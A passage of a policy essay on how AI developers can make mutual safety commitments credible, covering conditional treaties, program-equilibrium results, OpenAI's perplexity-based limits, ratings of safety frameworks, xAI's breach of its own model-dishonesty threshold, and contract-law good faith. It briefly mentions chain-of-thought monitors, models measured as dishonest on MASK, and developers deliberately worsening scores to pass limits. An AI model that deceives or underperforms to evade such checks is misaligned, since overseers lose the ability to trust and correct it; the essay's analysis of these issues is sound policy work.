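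Treaties usually deal with this by binding no one until enough parties have signed. The invented ratings from the two-company example in the opening section show why this helps. Mutual restraint was worth 4 to each company and mutual racing 2. If A signs and B doesn't, the agreement never takes effect and A gets 2, the same as if it hadn't signed. If both sign, each gets 4. Signing therefore can't make A worse off. This remains true even when pressing on alone would be worth 5, provided that the agreement is binding once in force, because otherwise each company will sign and then break its word.

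The hard part is choosing how many developers must sign before the commitments take effect. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it and has never come into force, because any one of them can block it. But if four of five AI developers are enough, the fifth can stay out and profit from the others' restraint. A rule based on the signatories' share of the most capable models, like the emissions test in the Paris Agreement, would at least ensure that they include major developers.

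A deadline also helps. Without one, a company loses nothing by signing last, so everyone may wait. A commitment such as "We will start on 1 June if four of us have signed by then" gives each company a reason to decide by that date.

Another remedy is to make a promise depend on what rivals have done instead of what they have promised. Because those actions have already happened, the promises aren't circular, but somebody has to go first. Going first is less of a disadvantage if the parties take small steps, each of which depends on the last. OpenAI took such a step in November 2026, when it published measurements of its models that developers usually keep secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that comparable figures from other companies were not available. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,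 called on Anthropic, Google and the other developers to publish theirs.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a computer program that can read the other's code before choosing a move. One such program holds back if the other program is identical to it and presses on otherwise. If both players submit this program, both hold back and get 4. If one player submits a different program to try to get 5, the opponent's program presses on and that player gets 2, so neither can gain by switching.

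Comparing two texts avoids the circularity because it requires no prediction. But the program presses on if the texts differ at all, even when the difference is harmless, such as an extra space. This is the strictest possible version of the wording standard, and two companies that wrote their frameworks separately would always fail it.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and colleagues extended the idea in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) to commitments in general, where each player's commitment can depend on the other's. They showed that, in two-player games, suitable conditional commitments can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Mutual restraint is such an outcome, but so are many lopsided ones in which one player holds back much more than the other, and the theorem doesn't determine which bargain the players will reach.

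Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues removed the need for identical code in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will hold back against it, and holds back only if it finds one. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, but they don't, for the following reason:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs hold back.
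2. If there is a proof of P, each program will find a proof that the other holds back, and so will hold back itself. "If P has a proof, then P is true" therefore follows from the way the programs work.
3. A result in logic called Löb's theorem holds that any suitable formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
4. So P has a proof, both programs find it, and both hold back.

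If two parties each commit to "I will if you will", they could consistently both cooperate or both refuse, but if each commits to "I will if I can prove you will", the only consistent outcome is that both cooperate. FairBot, a program that follows the second rule, bases its decision on what its opponent will do, so it can cooperate with a program written in quite different code.

All three results assume far more transparency than AI developers have. In them, each player can read the other's entire program, knows that this program is the one that will run, and knows that neither player can change their program after reading the other's. A safety framework, by contrast, is a document that people interpret and can amend. The more discretion a company keeps, and the more easily it can revise the text, the less a rival can prove about its conduct. A company that wants others to wait for it therefore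 has a reason to write narrow, predictable clauses, even if it loses some flexibility.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

If each developer has its own threshold, they could instead agree on a shared one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a measure of how well a model predicts text. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict vast amounts of data, and that later techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

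A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over a passage of *N* tokens, its log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power L. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score about 0.69, which is a perplexity of 2.

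OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures below come from Hindustan Times and from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The conversion to perplexity assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
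| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. He considers this urgent because AI could help discover fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety work would keep up.

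Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they proposed two principles: there should be adjustable limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the first threshold would focus on monitorability, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

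OpenAI presented this partly as an answer to the problem of acting alone. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, the company gave the pause as an example of a safety decision it has to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

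### What a common yardstick would settle

A shared measure would mostly settle the threshold, for which frameworks now use different terms that mean different things. It would also help with scope. A developer can measure perplexity during training, before any employee or customer has used the model, so the limit could cover models that never leave the company. Because the measure is a number, two companies would have less room to disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

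The developers would first have to agree on how to calculate the score. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities add up to 300 for each. If one model divides the passage into 300 tokens, its average score per token is 1.00. If the other divides it into 400, its average is 0.75. A limit of 0.80 would stop the second model but not the first, although they predict equally well.

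Developers can easily answer this objection by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Choosing the text is harder, because no other developer can use OpenAI's private code and a public sample would soon end up in training data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, has also suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and critics note that recent models train more heavily on code.

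In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured models with public weights on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. The choice of text made little difference to his main result. This suggests that fresh text could serve as a common sample, though someone would still have to run the test on each company's unreleased models.

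A more serious weakness is that perplexity leaves out everything a developer does after pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki concedes step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. On Mowshowitz's reading of the published scores, GPT-5.2 had barely better pretraining than GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. If he is right, a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time.

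To estimate this gap, Ivanov compared the perplexity of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most cut the speed of progress roughly in half. Ivanov cautions that it may not, and a limit would probably push companies to work harder on the techniques it didn't cover.

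Developers could also cheat, because under this limit a company would gain by making its model look less capable than it is. Most benchmarks reward high scores, so developers have little reason to underperform on them. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Companies would look for subtler ways to get a worse score.

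The number also doesn't identify a danger, whereas a biological-weapons threshold is at least tied to a specific harm. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he expects surprises near 0.7. He also warns that perplexity has a floor because some text is inherently unpredictable. Nobody knows where that floor is, but he expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. Evenly spaced limits would then allow increasingly large leaps between safety checks.

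The remaining parts of the commitment are still open. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters found that Pachocki had not specified the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. InfoCom adds that the 30 November proposal doesn't settle how to enforce the limits or what governments would do, and that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Two companies could agree to stop at 0.70 and then disagree about whether either was entitled to continue. It also matters who can adjust the limits, since a company that can raise its own limit has kept the right to revise its commitment.

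Mowshowitz thinks it would be fine for companies to begin by publishing figures that can't be compared across laboratories, because how each company's models change over time matters most at first. These figures would give rivals an early warning when one of them speeds up, and companies could publish them without the agreement on tokens and test data that a common limit would require.

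## What published policies can prove

The easiest way to check on a rival is to read its safety framework, because most leading developers publish theirs. A reader who goes through the commitment part by part can establish that it exists, what triggers it and how much discretion the company has kept, but not whether the company does what it promised.

Published policies can also rule out a match more easily than they can confirm one. Suppose company A is looking for a promise to delay, and company B has written only that it "may consider" a delay. A can rule out a match, because B has made no such promise in public. If B has written that it will delay, A still has to find out whether B would admit that a model had crossed the threshold.

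### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed reading so far is by SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on 65 criteria based on those practices, from 0 per cent if the framework didn't mention the subject to 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). They then averaged each company's scores, weighting the criteria by importance.

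The totals ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. OpenAI scored 33, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. Anthropic's score is for the policy it had in 2025, before it dropped its promise to pause. The benchmark was deliberately demanding, so a low total does not mean that a company is reckless. The scores on individual criteria are more useful to a counterparty than the totals.

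| What a counterparty might look for | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| A binding promise to halt if safeguards fall short | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%; the other eight scored 25% or less |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks | No company scored above 10% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Only Anthropic scored above 25% |
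| Internal audit of risk management | Seven of the twelve scored 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve scored 0% |

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and their executives usually had final authority. Even xAI's score of 50 per cent on halting was for a statement that it "may" shut a system down.

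Some of this vagueness is a choice. A company that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. It would score 75 per cent on governance (who decides and who checks them), against a median of 20, so other companies have already shown how to write these commitments. It would score only 28 per cent on defining and measuring acceptable risk, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this well. A rival's failure to say who can stop a release is therefore stronger evidence of deliberate vagueness than its failure to state what probability of disaster it would tolerate.

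The study found that some developers measure risk in relative terms. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so its commitment may never take effect if another company's model already enables that scenario. Google DeepMind judges its models against what is "widely available", and in 2025 it added a provision that lets it use marginal risk to justify releases.

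Comparing versions of a policy can show that a commitment has weakened. Google DeepMind's second framework described dangerous automation of AI research as a substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, while its third says only that the acceleration is substantial "from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Neither company gave a clear reason, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes were made because of something the company had learned or to give it more leeway.

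Total scores are a poor guide to whether two companies match. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart overall but 14 points apart on governance. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Stelling and colleagues, who read only the frameworks, put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

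### Looking for proof of performance

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies could show that they had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed.

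A company earned a point only if the researchers found adequate evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Most companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but a company with excellent security may have good reason not to describe it.

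High scores can mislead too. The companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them, with 14 of the 16 getting full credit. Many got it because they didn't make sound or image models and so had nothing to mark. A counterparty could likewise credit a rival for a promise that has never applied to it.

Vague wording made even this exercise difficult. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of 480, about three quarters, and they name ambiguity in the commitments as a main cause of the disagreements. One commitment was to "protect children", with no indication of what would be enough. The paper also gives two averages for the protection of model weights, 17 and 23 per cent. The gap is exactly the difference between giving Palantir no marks and full marks, and the paper's text and table of scores differ on which it gets. If researchers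 who publish all their reasoning can reach both answers, two competitors with money at stake will also find room to disagree.

### Signatures without frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025. By mid-2026, twenty companies had signed and twelve of them had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and tracks these policies.

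METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. An older copy of METR's list had seven companies with no published framework, but NVIDIA has since produced one.

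A Seoul signature is therefore weak evidence of a matching commitment. Companies that signed promised to write a safety policy with risk thresholds, but more than a year after the deadline, eight of them (two fifths) had not published one that covers severe risks.

A missing framework doesn't prove that a company takes no precautions. DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed at Seoul nor published a framework. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) records that both were among 17 Chinese companies that pledged in December 2024 to assess their models' safety before release. DeepSeek has also reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, including self-replication and hacking, but it hasn't published the results, so a rival can't rely on those tests.

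### xAI's honesty threshold

The clearest case of a company departing from its published policy is xAI, which makes the Grok models. In August 2025 it adopted an unusually precise rule, which required a system to meet a criterion of "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before release, as quoted in the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief but explicitly states something else.

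About a week later, xAI released a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. xAI's safety report, the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9 per cent, above the limit of 50 per cent. xAI had tested the final version before release, so it knew the result.

The card doesn't mention the threshold. In it, xAI writes that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model is for coding and the company doesn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI had run the test outside the coding software in which people would normally use the model, and the rate might have been different inside it. But the rule as quoted makes no exception for coding models, and xAI notes in the same card that customers can use this one for general chat. By xAI's own figures, the claim that it released a model outside its threshold is correct.

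The evidence about its other models is less clear. Microsoft's model catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives Grok 4 Fast a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering and 63 per cent when it doesn't. Whether that broke the rule depends on whether the limit applied to each mode separately. In her essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was just under the limit at 49 per cent.

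xAI had departed from its framework before. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report, although its draft framework had promised to share test results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Fortune). The draft also contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded them and that xAI left them out of the final version a month later.

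Outsiders caught the August breach only because xAI had published both a numerical target and a result that fell short of it. The press still took about a month to notice. AI Lab Watch pointed out the violation, and Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported it the week California's governor signed a law requiring such companies to follow their own policies.

### Disputes that the wording can't settle

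When a promise is less precise, outsiders may be unable to agree on whether the company kept it, even with all the relevant documents. Gallagher describes two such disputes from February 2026.

OpenAI classified a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity. Critics said that under the Preparedness Framework this rating called for safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous.

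In its framework, Google promises new tests whenever an update brings "a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied because Deep Think ran on that model. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report, which led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model.

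No independent body had the authority to rule on either case before release, so a competitor with a commercial interest in the answer would have had to decide for itself.

### When text deserves more weight

Precise promises are stronger evidence than vague ones because a company can be caught breaking them. For the same reason, a company that makes precise promises can look worse in the public record of breaches. xAI's limit of 50 per cent on dishonesty made it possible to show that 71.9 per cent was too high. Nobody could have shown this if xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptable". A counterparty that ranks its rivals by their known breaches will therefore favour those whose promises are too vague for anyone to prove a breach. It should first check how many of each rival's promises an outsider could have caught it breaking.

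A written commitment also deserves more weight when the company might soon have to act on it. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on 65 criteria, and on 24 of them the highest score went to a company outside the five they considered leaders in model capabilities. Smaller companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to promise to halt at a level of ability that their models are far from reaching.

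A third sign is whether the company links its promises to what it has done. Anthropic keeps a public page that lists its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on each. Wang and colleagues recommend this page as a model for others. It contains only Anthropic's own account, but it gives a rival specific claims to check.

A finding that a rival has a matching commitment applies only to the version of the policy that someone read, so it needs a date and has to be checked again after each revision. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 during 2026.

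### What the law requires

Legal force should make a published promise more credible, because breaking it then carries a penalty. Three sets of rules now cover safety frameworks. The table draws on the comparison by Zhang and colleagues and takes the California fine from Stelling and colleagues.

| Rules | What a large developer must do | Who receives the framework | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
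| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework on catastrophic risk, covering its tests and its safeguards, and follow it | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish a framework describing its tests and safeguards in detail, and carry it out | The public | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
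| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Set up a framework before putting a model on the market, with levels of risk defined by measurable abilities | The EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU code is voluntary, but if developers of the most capable models don't sign it, they must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. A signatory's framework must include at least one risk level that describes abilities no current model has, so that the company has to plan ahead.

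SB 53 is currently the most useful of the three to a competitor. It requires a company to publish its framework and to give public reasons for any material change within 30 days, and it makes departing from the framework a possible offence. The duty to give reasons addresses the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues complained about. But they also point out that what would count as a violation is still unclear. A regulator could find it as hard as anyone else to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate".

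The EU code may be less useful to a competitor, because a rival cannot necessarily read a framework filed with the AI Office, but its penalties are far heavier. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue in early 2026 at nearly $20 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a company of that size takes in in less than half an hour. An EU fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be nearly $600 million.

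### Does liability make promises vaguer?

One objection to laws that let a state fine a company for breaking its own framework is that they give the company's lawyers a reason to remove anything specific enough to break.

Anthropic's conduct gives this some support. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework is much thinner and defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI also has a separate framework for legal purposes.

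xAI's precise threshold has gone too. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, the sections on loss of control and on accepting risk give no figure for MASK or any other test. xAI promises to proceed only if it has determined the risks "to be acceptable". This sounds firmer than the old rule, but an outsider can't check it.

Yet the same document is fuller in other respects than the August 2025 version. The older framework contained little about security beyond xAI's claim to have "appropriate" standards. The new one names the standards and commits the company to a full risk assessment at least once a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern at five leading developers. They published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe, but these had "weak teeth" and sometimes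 lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

The timing also makes liability less likely to be the main cause. xAI and Google DeepMind softened their wording in August and September 2025, before California's bill became law, though they may have expected it, and the EU had already published its code that July. But companies evidently weaken their promises even without the threat of a fine. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from its voluntary policy, which it had kept separate from its legal one, and gave reasons that were about competition.

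If California's fine is too small to deter a violation, fear of the fine alone would not make companies write vague commitments. They may plausibly fear something else, such as the publicity of a lawsuit, but that fear would also give them a reason to keep the promises they do make.

The objection is strongest against laws that let each company decide what to promise, because a company can then lower its legal risk by promising less. A law can prevent this by setting minimum contents, such as a numerical threshold and a named person with the power to stop a release. Gallagher argues for minimum standards of this kind. She also reports the opposing view of Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are. In response, she proposes borrowing from accounting, where the rules are written by an expert private body under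 a government regulator, not by the audited companies. No such body exists for AI, so the terms a company reads in a rival's framework are still ones the rival chose for itself.

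## Technical review and information sharing between competitors

Under current competitor clauses, each company judges the evidence about its rivals, even though its own duties depend on that evidence. Anthropic commits to using its "best judgment" when it lacks information about competitors and its "best efforts" when it assesses their safeguards. Neither phrase has a settled meaning in AI policy, but courts have long interpreted similar promises in contracts. A safety framework isn't a contract between rivals, so a competitor usually couldn't sue over a bad finding. The contract cases are still useful because they define good faith and show when honesty is enough to keep such a promise.

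### Honest belief and reasonable conduct

Good faith can mean honestly believing what you claim, or behaving as reasonable people in your position would. American law uses both meanings. The Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, requires both "honesty in fact" and following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow, recognises a duty of good faith in every contract. The official comment links this duty to the parties' common purpose and to what each can justifiably expect of the other.

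In *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations*, the law professor Jay Feinman criticises courts that quote these definitions and then demand proof of a bad motive. In his view, a party can breach the duty without intending to. He also describes Steven Burton's narrower theory, under which a party acts in bad faith when it tries to take back an opportunity it gave up by making the contract. This theory fits competitor clauses well. A developer that promises to delay if its rivals are careful gives up the opportunity to launch early in that case. If it later demands impossible proof of their care so that it can launch anyway, it is trying to take that opportunity back.

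Section 228 covers promises that depend on one party being satisfied. Courts prefer to test whether a reasonable person in that party's position would be satisfied, when it is practicable to determine this. Otherwise, the test is whether the party is honestly satisfied.

Judge Richard Posner (1983), in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.*, applied the reasonable-person test to the walls of a General Motors factory. General Motors' representative had rejected the aluminium siding because its finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. The contract gave General Motors the final word on quality and "artistic effect", but the supplier sued for the unpaid $23,000 and won. Posner upheld the verdict, reasoning that a buyer of unpainted aluminium for a factory was probably not reserving a right to reject it on taste, whereas someone who commissions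 a portrait may refuse it if he honestly dislikes it. Posner was trying to work out what the parties would have agreed to had they foreseen the dispute, given that a supplier who had to satisfy the buyer's personal taste would have charged more.

A California case is closer to a competitor clause, because the condition depended on outsiders. A property developer had agreed to buy land if an agent obtained leases for his planned shopping center that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". The seller backed out and argued that the developer had promised nothing, since he could always declare himself dissatisfied. In *Mattei v. Hopper*, Justice Spence (1958) rejected this argument. Judging a lease involved too many factors for a reasonable-person test, including the rent, the length of the lease and the tenant's finances. But the developer's dissatisfaction still had to be genuine, and it had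 to concern the leases, not the bargain itself.

Honesty also requires some effort to meet the conditions of a deal. Open Casebook's *Breach*, which reprints parts of the Restatement, gives the example of a house sale that depends on a bank approving the buyer's mortgage. The buyer has not promised that the bank will approve, but a court will require reasonable efforts to persuade it. LexPlug's *Western Hills, Oregon, Ltd. v. Pfau* summarises a similar ruling about buyers who needed a "satisfactory" development plan. They had to try in good faith to get the city's approval, and they couldn't reject the plan over a utility cost they had already known about.

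These rules suggest that a developer judges a rival in good faith if it honestly believes its finding, makes a real effort to examine the evidence, and bases the finding on the rival's commitments rather than on the finding's consequences. The finding is reasonable if a competent reviewer with the same evidence could have reached it. Suppose company A must delay a model if company B has a matching commitment, and A finds that B has none.

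| How A reached its finding | In good faith? | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| A read B's framework, tested its public model and questioned its staff. Most outside experts disagree with A's conclusion. | Yes | Doubtful |
| A relied by mistake on a version of the framework that B had replaced. | Perhaps, if A had made a real effort | No |
| B offered to show A its evidence in confidence, and A never looked. | No | No |
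| A's reviewers thought B's commitment matched, but the evidence was thin and executives overruled them to protect a launch. | No | Possibly |

The last case shows why a reasonable-looking report is not enough. An outsider may find nothing wrong with it, because the dishonesty lies in how the company reached its conclusion.

### What "best judgment" and "best efforts" would require

Section 228 would apply different tests to different parts of Anthropic's appendix. Other knowledgeable people can judge whether a rival's framework contains a particular promise or whether its classifier blocks dangerous requests, so the reasonable-person test is practicable for those questions, and Anthropic's honest belief should not be enough.

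Whether a rival can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk is a matter of judgment, like whether a lease is satisfactory. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. Outsiders may be able to insist only that the company judge the rival's argument honestly after a proper inquiry.

"Best efforts" doesn't cover the search for evidence that would trigger the clause, but the mortgage example suggests a court would expect reasonable efforts there too. At a minimum, Anthropic would have to read its rivals' current frameworks and safety reports, test their public models, and ask each rival for evidence the rival couldn't publish, because Anthropic couldn't fairly cite a lack of information it had never asked for.

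The utility case also rules out lost revenue, however large, as a reason to find a rival's commitments unsatisfactory. A developer already knows that a delay will cost it revenue when it writes a competitor clause.

### The reviewer's conflict of interest

Commitments that depend on what rivals do give a developer an incentive to believe that its rivals are capable but careless about safety. Under matching and relaxation clauses, it benefits from judging their safeguards to be weak. Under Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead, Anthropic benefits from believing that its rivals are close behind.

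A rival reviewer can distort the finding without lying, by asking for another test whenever the evidence is unwelcome and stopping once it finds a flaw. Suppose developer A is reviewing developer B's commitment, which does match A's, and could judge it on any of ten criteria. Each criterion has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a shortfall. If A chooses one criterion beforehand, it has a 5 per cent chance of missing the match. If it can try all ten and rely on any failure, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

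Fixing the criteria in advance removes most of this freedom. But fixed criteria can become outdated, which is one reason Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models. A sensible compromise is to let the company revise its criteria between reviews, but not after it has seen the results they will be used to judge.

Using reviewers from outside the product line shields them from pressure by managers who have a launch date to meet. It does less to remove financial incentives, since a safety researcher who owns shares in the company also gains from a successful launch. Anthropic sets a stricter standard for the outsiders who review its risk reports. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The Trust can also request an outside review of any part of a risk report,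 so it could have outsiders check what Anthropic writes there about its competitors, though the policy doesn't make this automatic.

Courts treat a decision-maker's independence as a reason to defer to its judgment. In *Church v. Shanklin*, an 1892 California case, the parties to a land sale had chosen outsiders to decide whether the title was valid. The court held that the outsiders' conclusion was final if they had used "their best judgment in good faith". Courts have less reason to defer to a company judging its own obligations. They can also reject an independent expert's decision. In the Restatement's examples, an architect's honest refusal to certify a building stands even if other experts disagree, but not if he failed to inspect the work properly or made a gross mistake about the facts.

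A right of reply lets the rival correct the reviewer's mistakes before they affect anyone's decisions. The rival has its own conflict of interest, because it may gain if the reviewer has to delay, so the reviewer should weigh the reply as evidence rather than accept it as final. A deadline would stop either side from using the exchange to stall.

A company that publishes its finding on whether a rival has matched its commitments lets outsiders check how it reached that finding. The publication should give the criteria, the version of the framework, the evidence, the rival's reply and the conclusion. But a duty to publish findings wouldn't affect a company that never makes one. A better rule would require a finding on a schedule, even if the company can only say that it couldn't tell. Anthropic already publishes a risk report every three to six months, which would be a natural place for the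 finding. At least 200 of its employees see each report in full and can report violations of the policy anonymously, so if they disbelieved a finding, the company would find it hard to keep that quiet.

### What a rival can test from outside

A company can examine a product its rival sells without the rival's permission, as long as it follows the terms of use. How much it can learn depends on which part of the commitment it wants to check.

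| What the rival has promised | What a competitor can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its model refuses dangerous requests | The public model's answers, preferably with outside filters relaxed | Versions the rival has not released |
| Its classifiers block misuse | The product with all its filters on | Exemptions for trusted users, and later changes |
| It won't release a model above a threshold without safeguards | The released model's abilities and visible safeguards | What the rival knew before release, and when |
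| It protects its model weights from theft | Almost nothing without breaking in | Nearly everything |
| It restricts and monitors internal use | Nothing directly | Everything |
| It will delay training if necessary | Nothing directly | The original schedule and any change to it |

Outside tests are most useful for checking protection against misuse by customers. They reveal least about the promises that matter most in a race, which concern unreleased models. A competitor can also disprove a claim more easily than confirm one, because a single reliable jailbreak shows that a safeguard can be bypassed, while many failed attempts may only show that the testers lacked skill.

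### The 2025 cross-testing exercise

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, and OpenAI (2025) describes OpenAI's.

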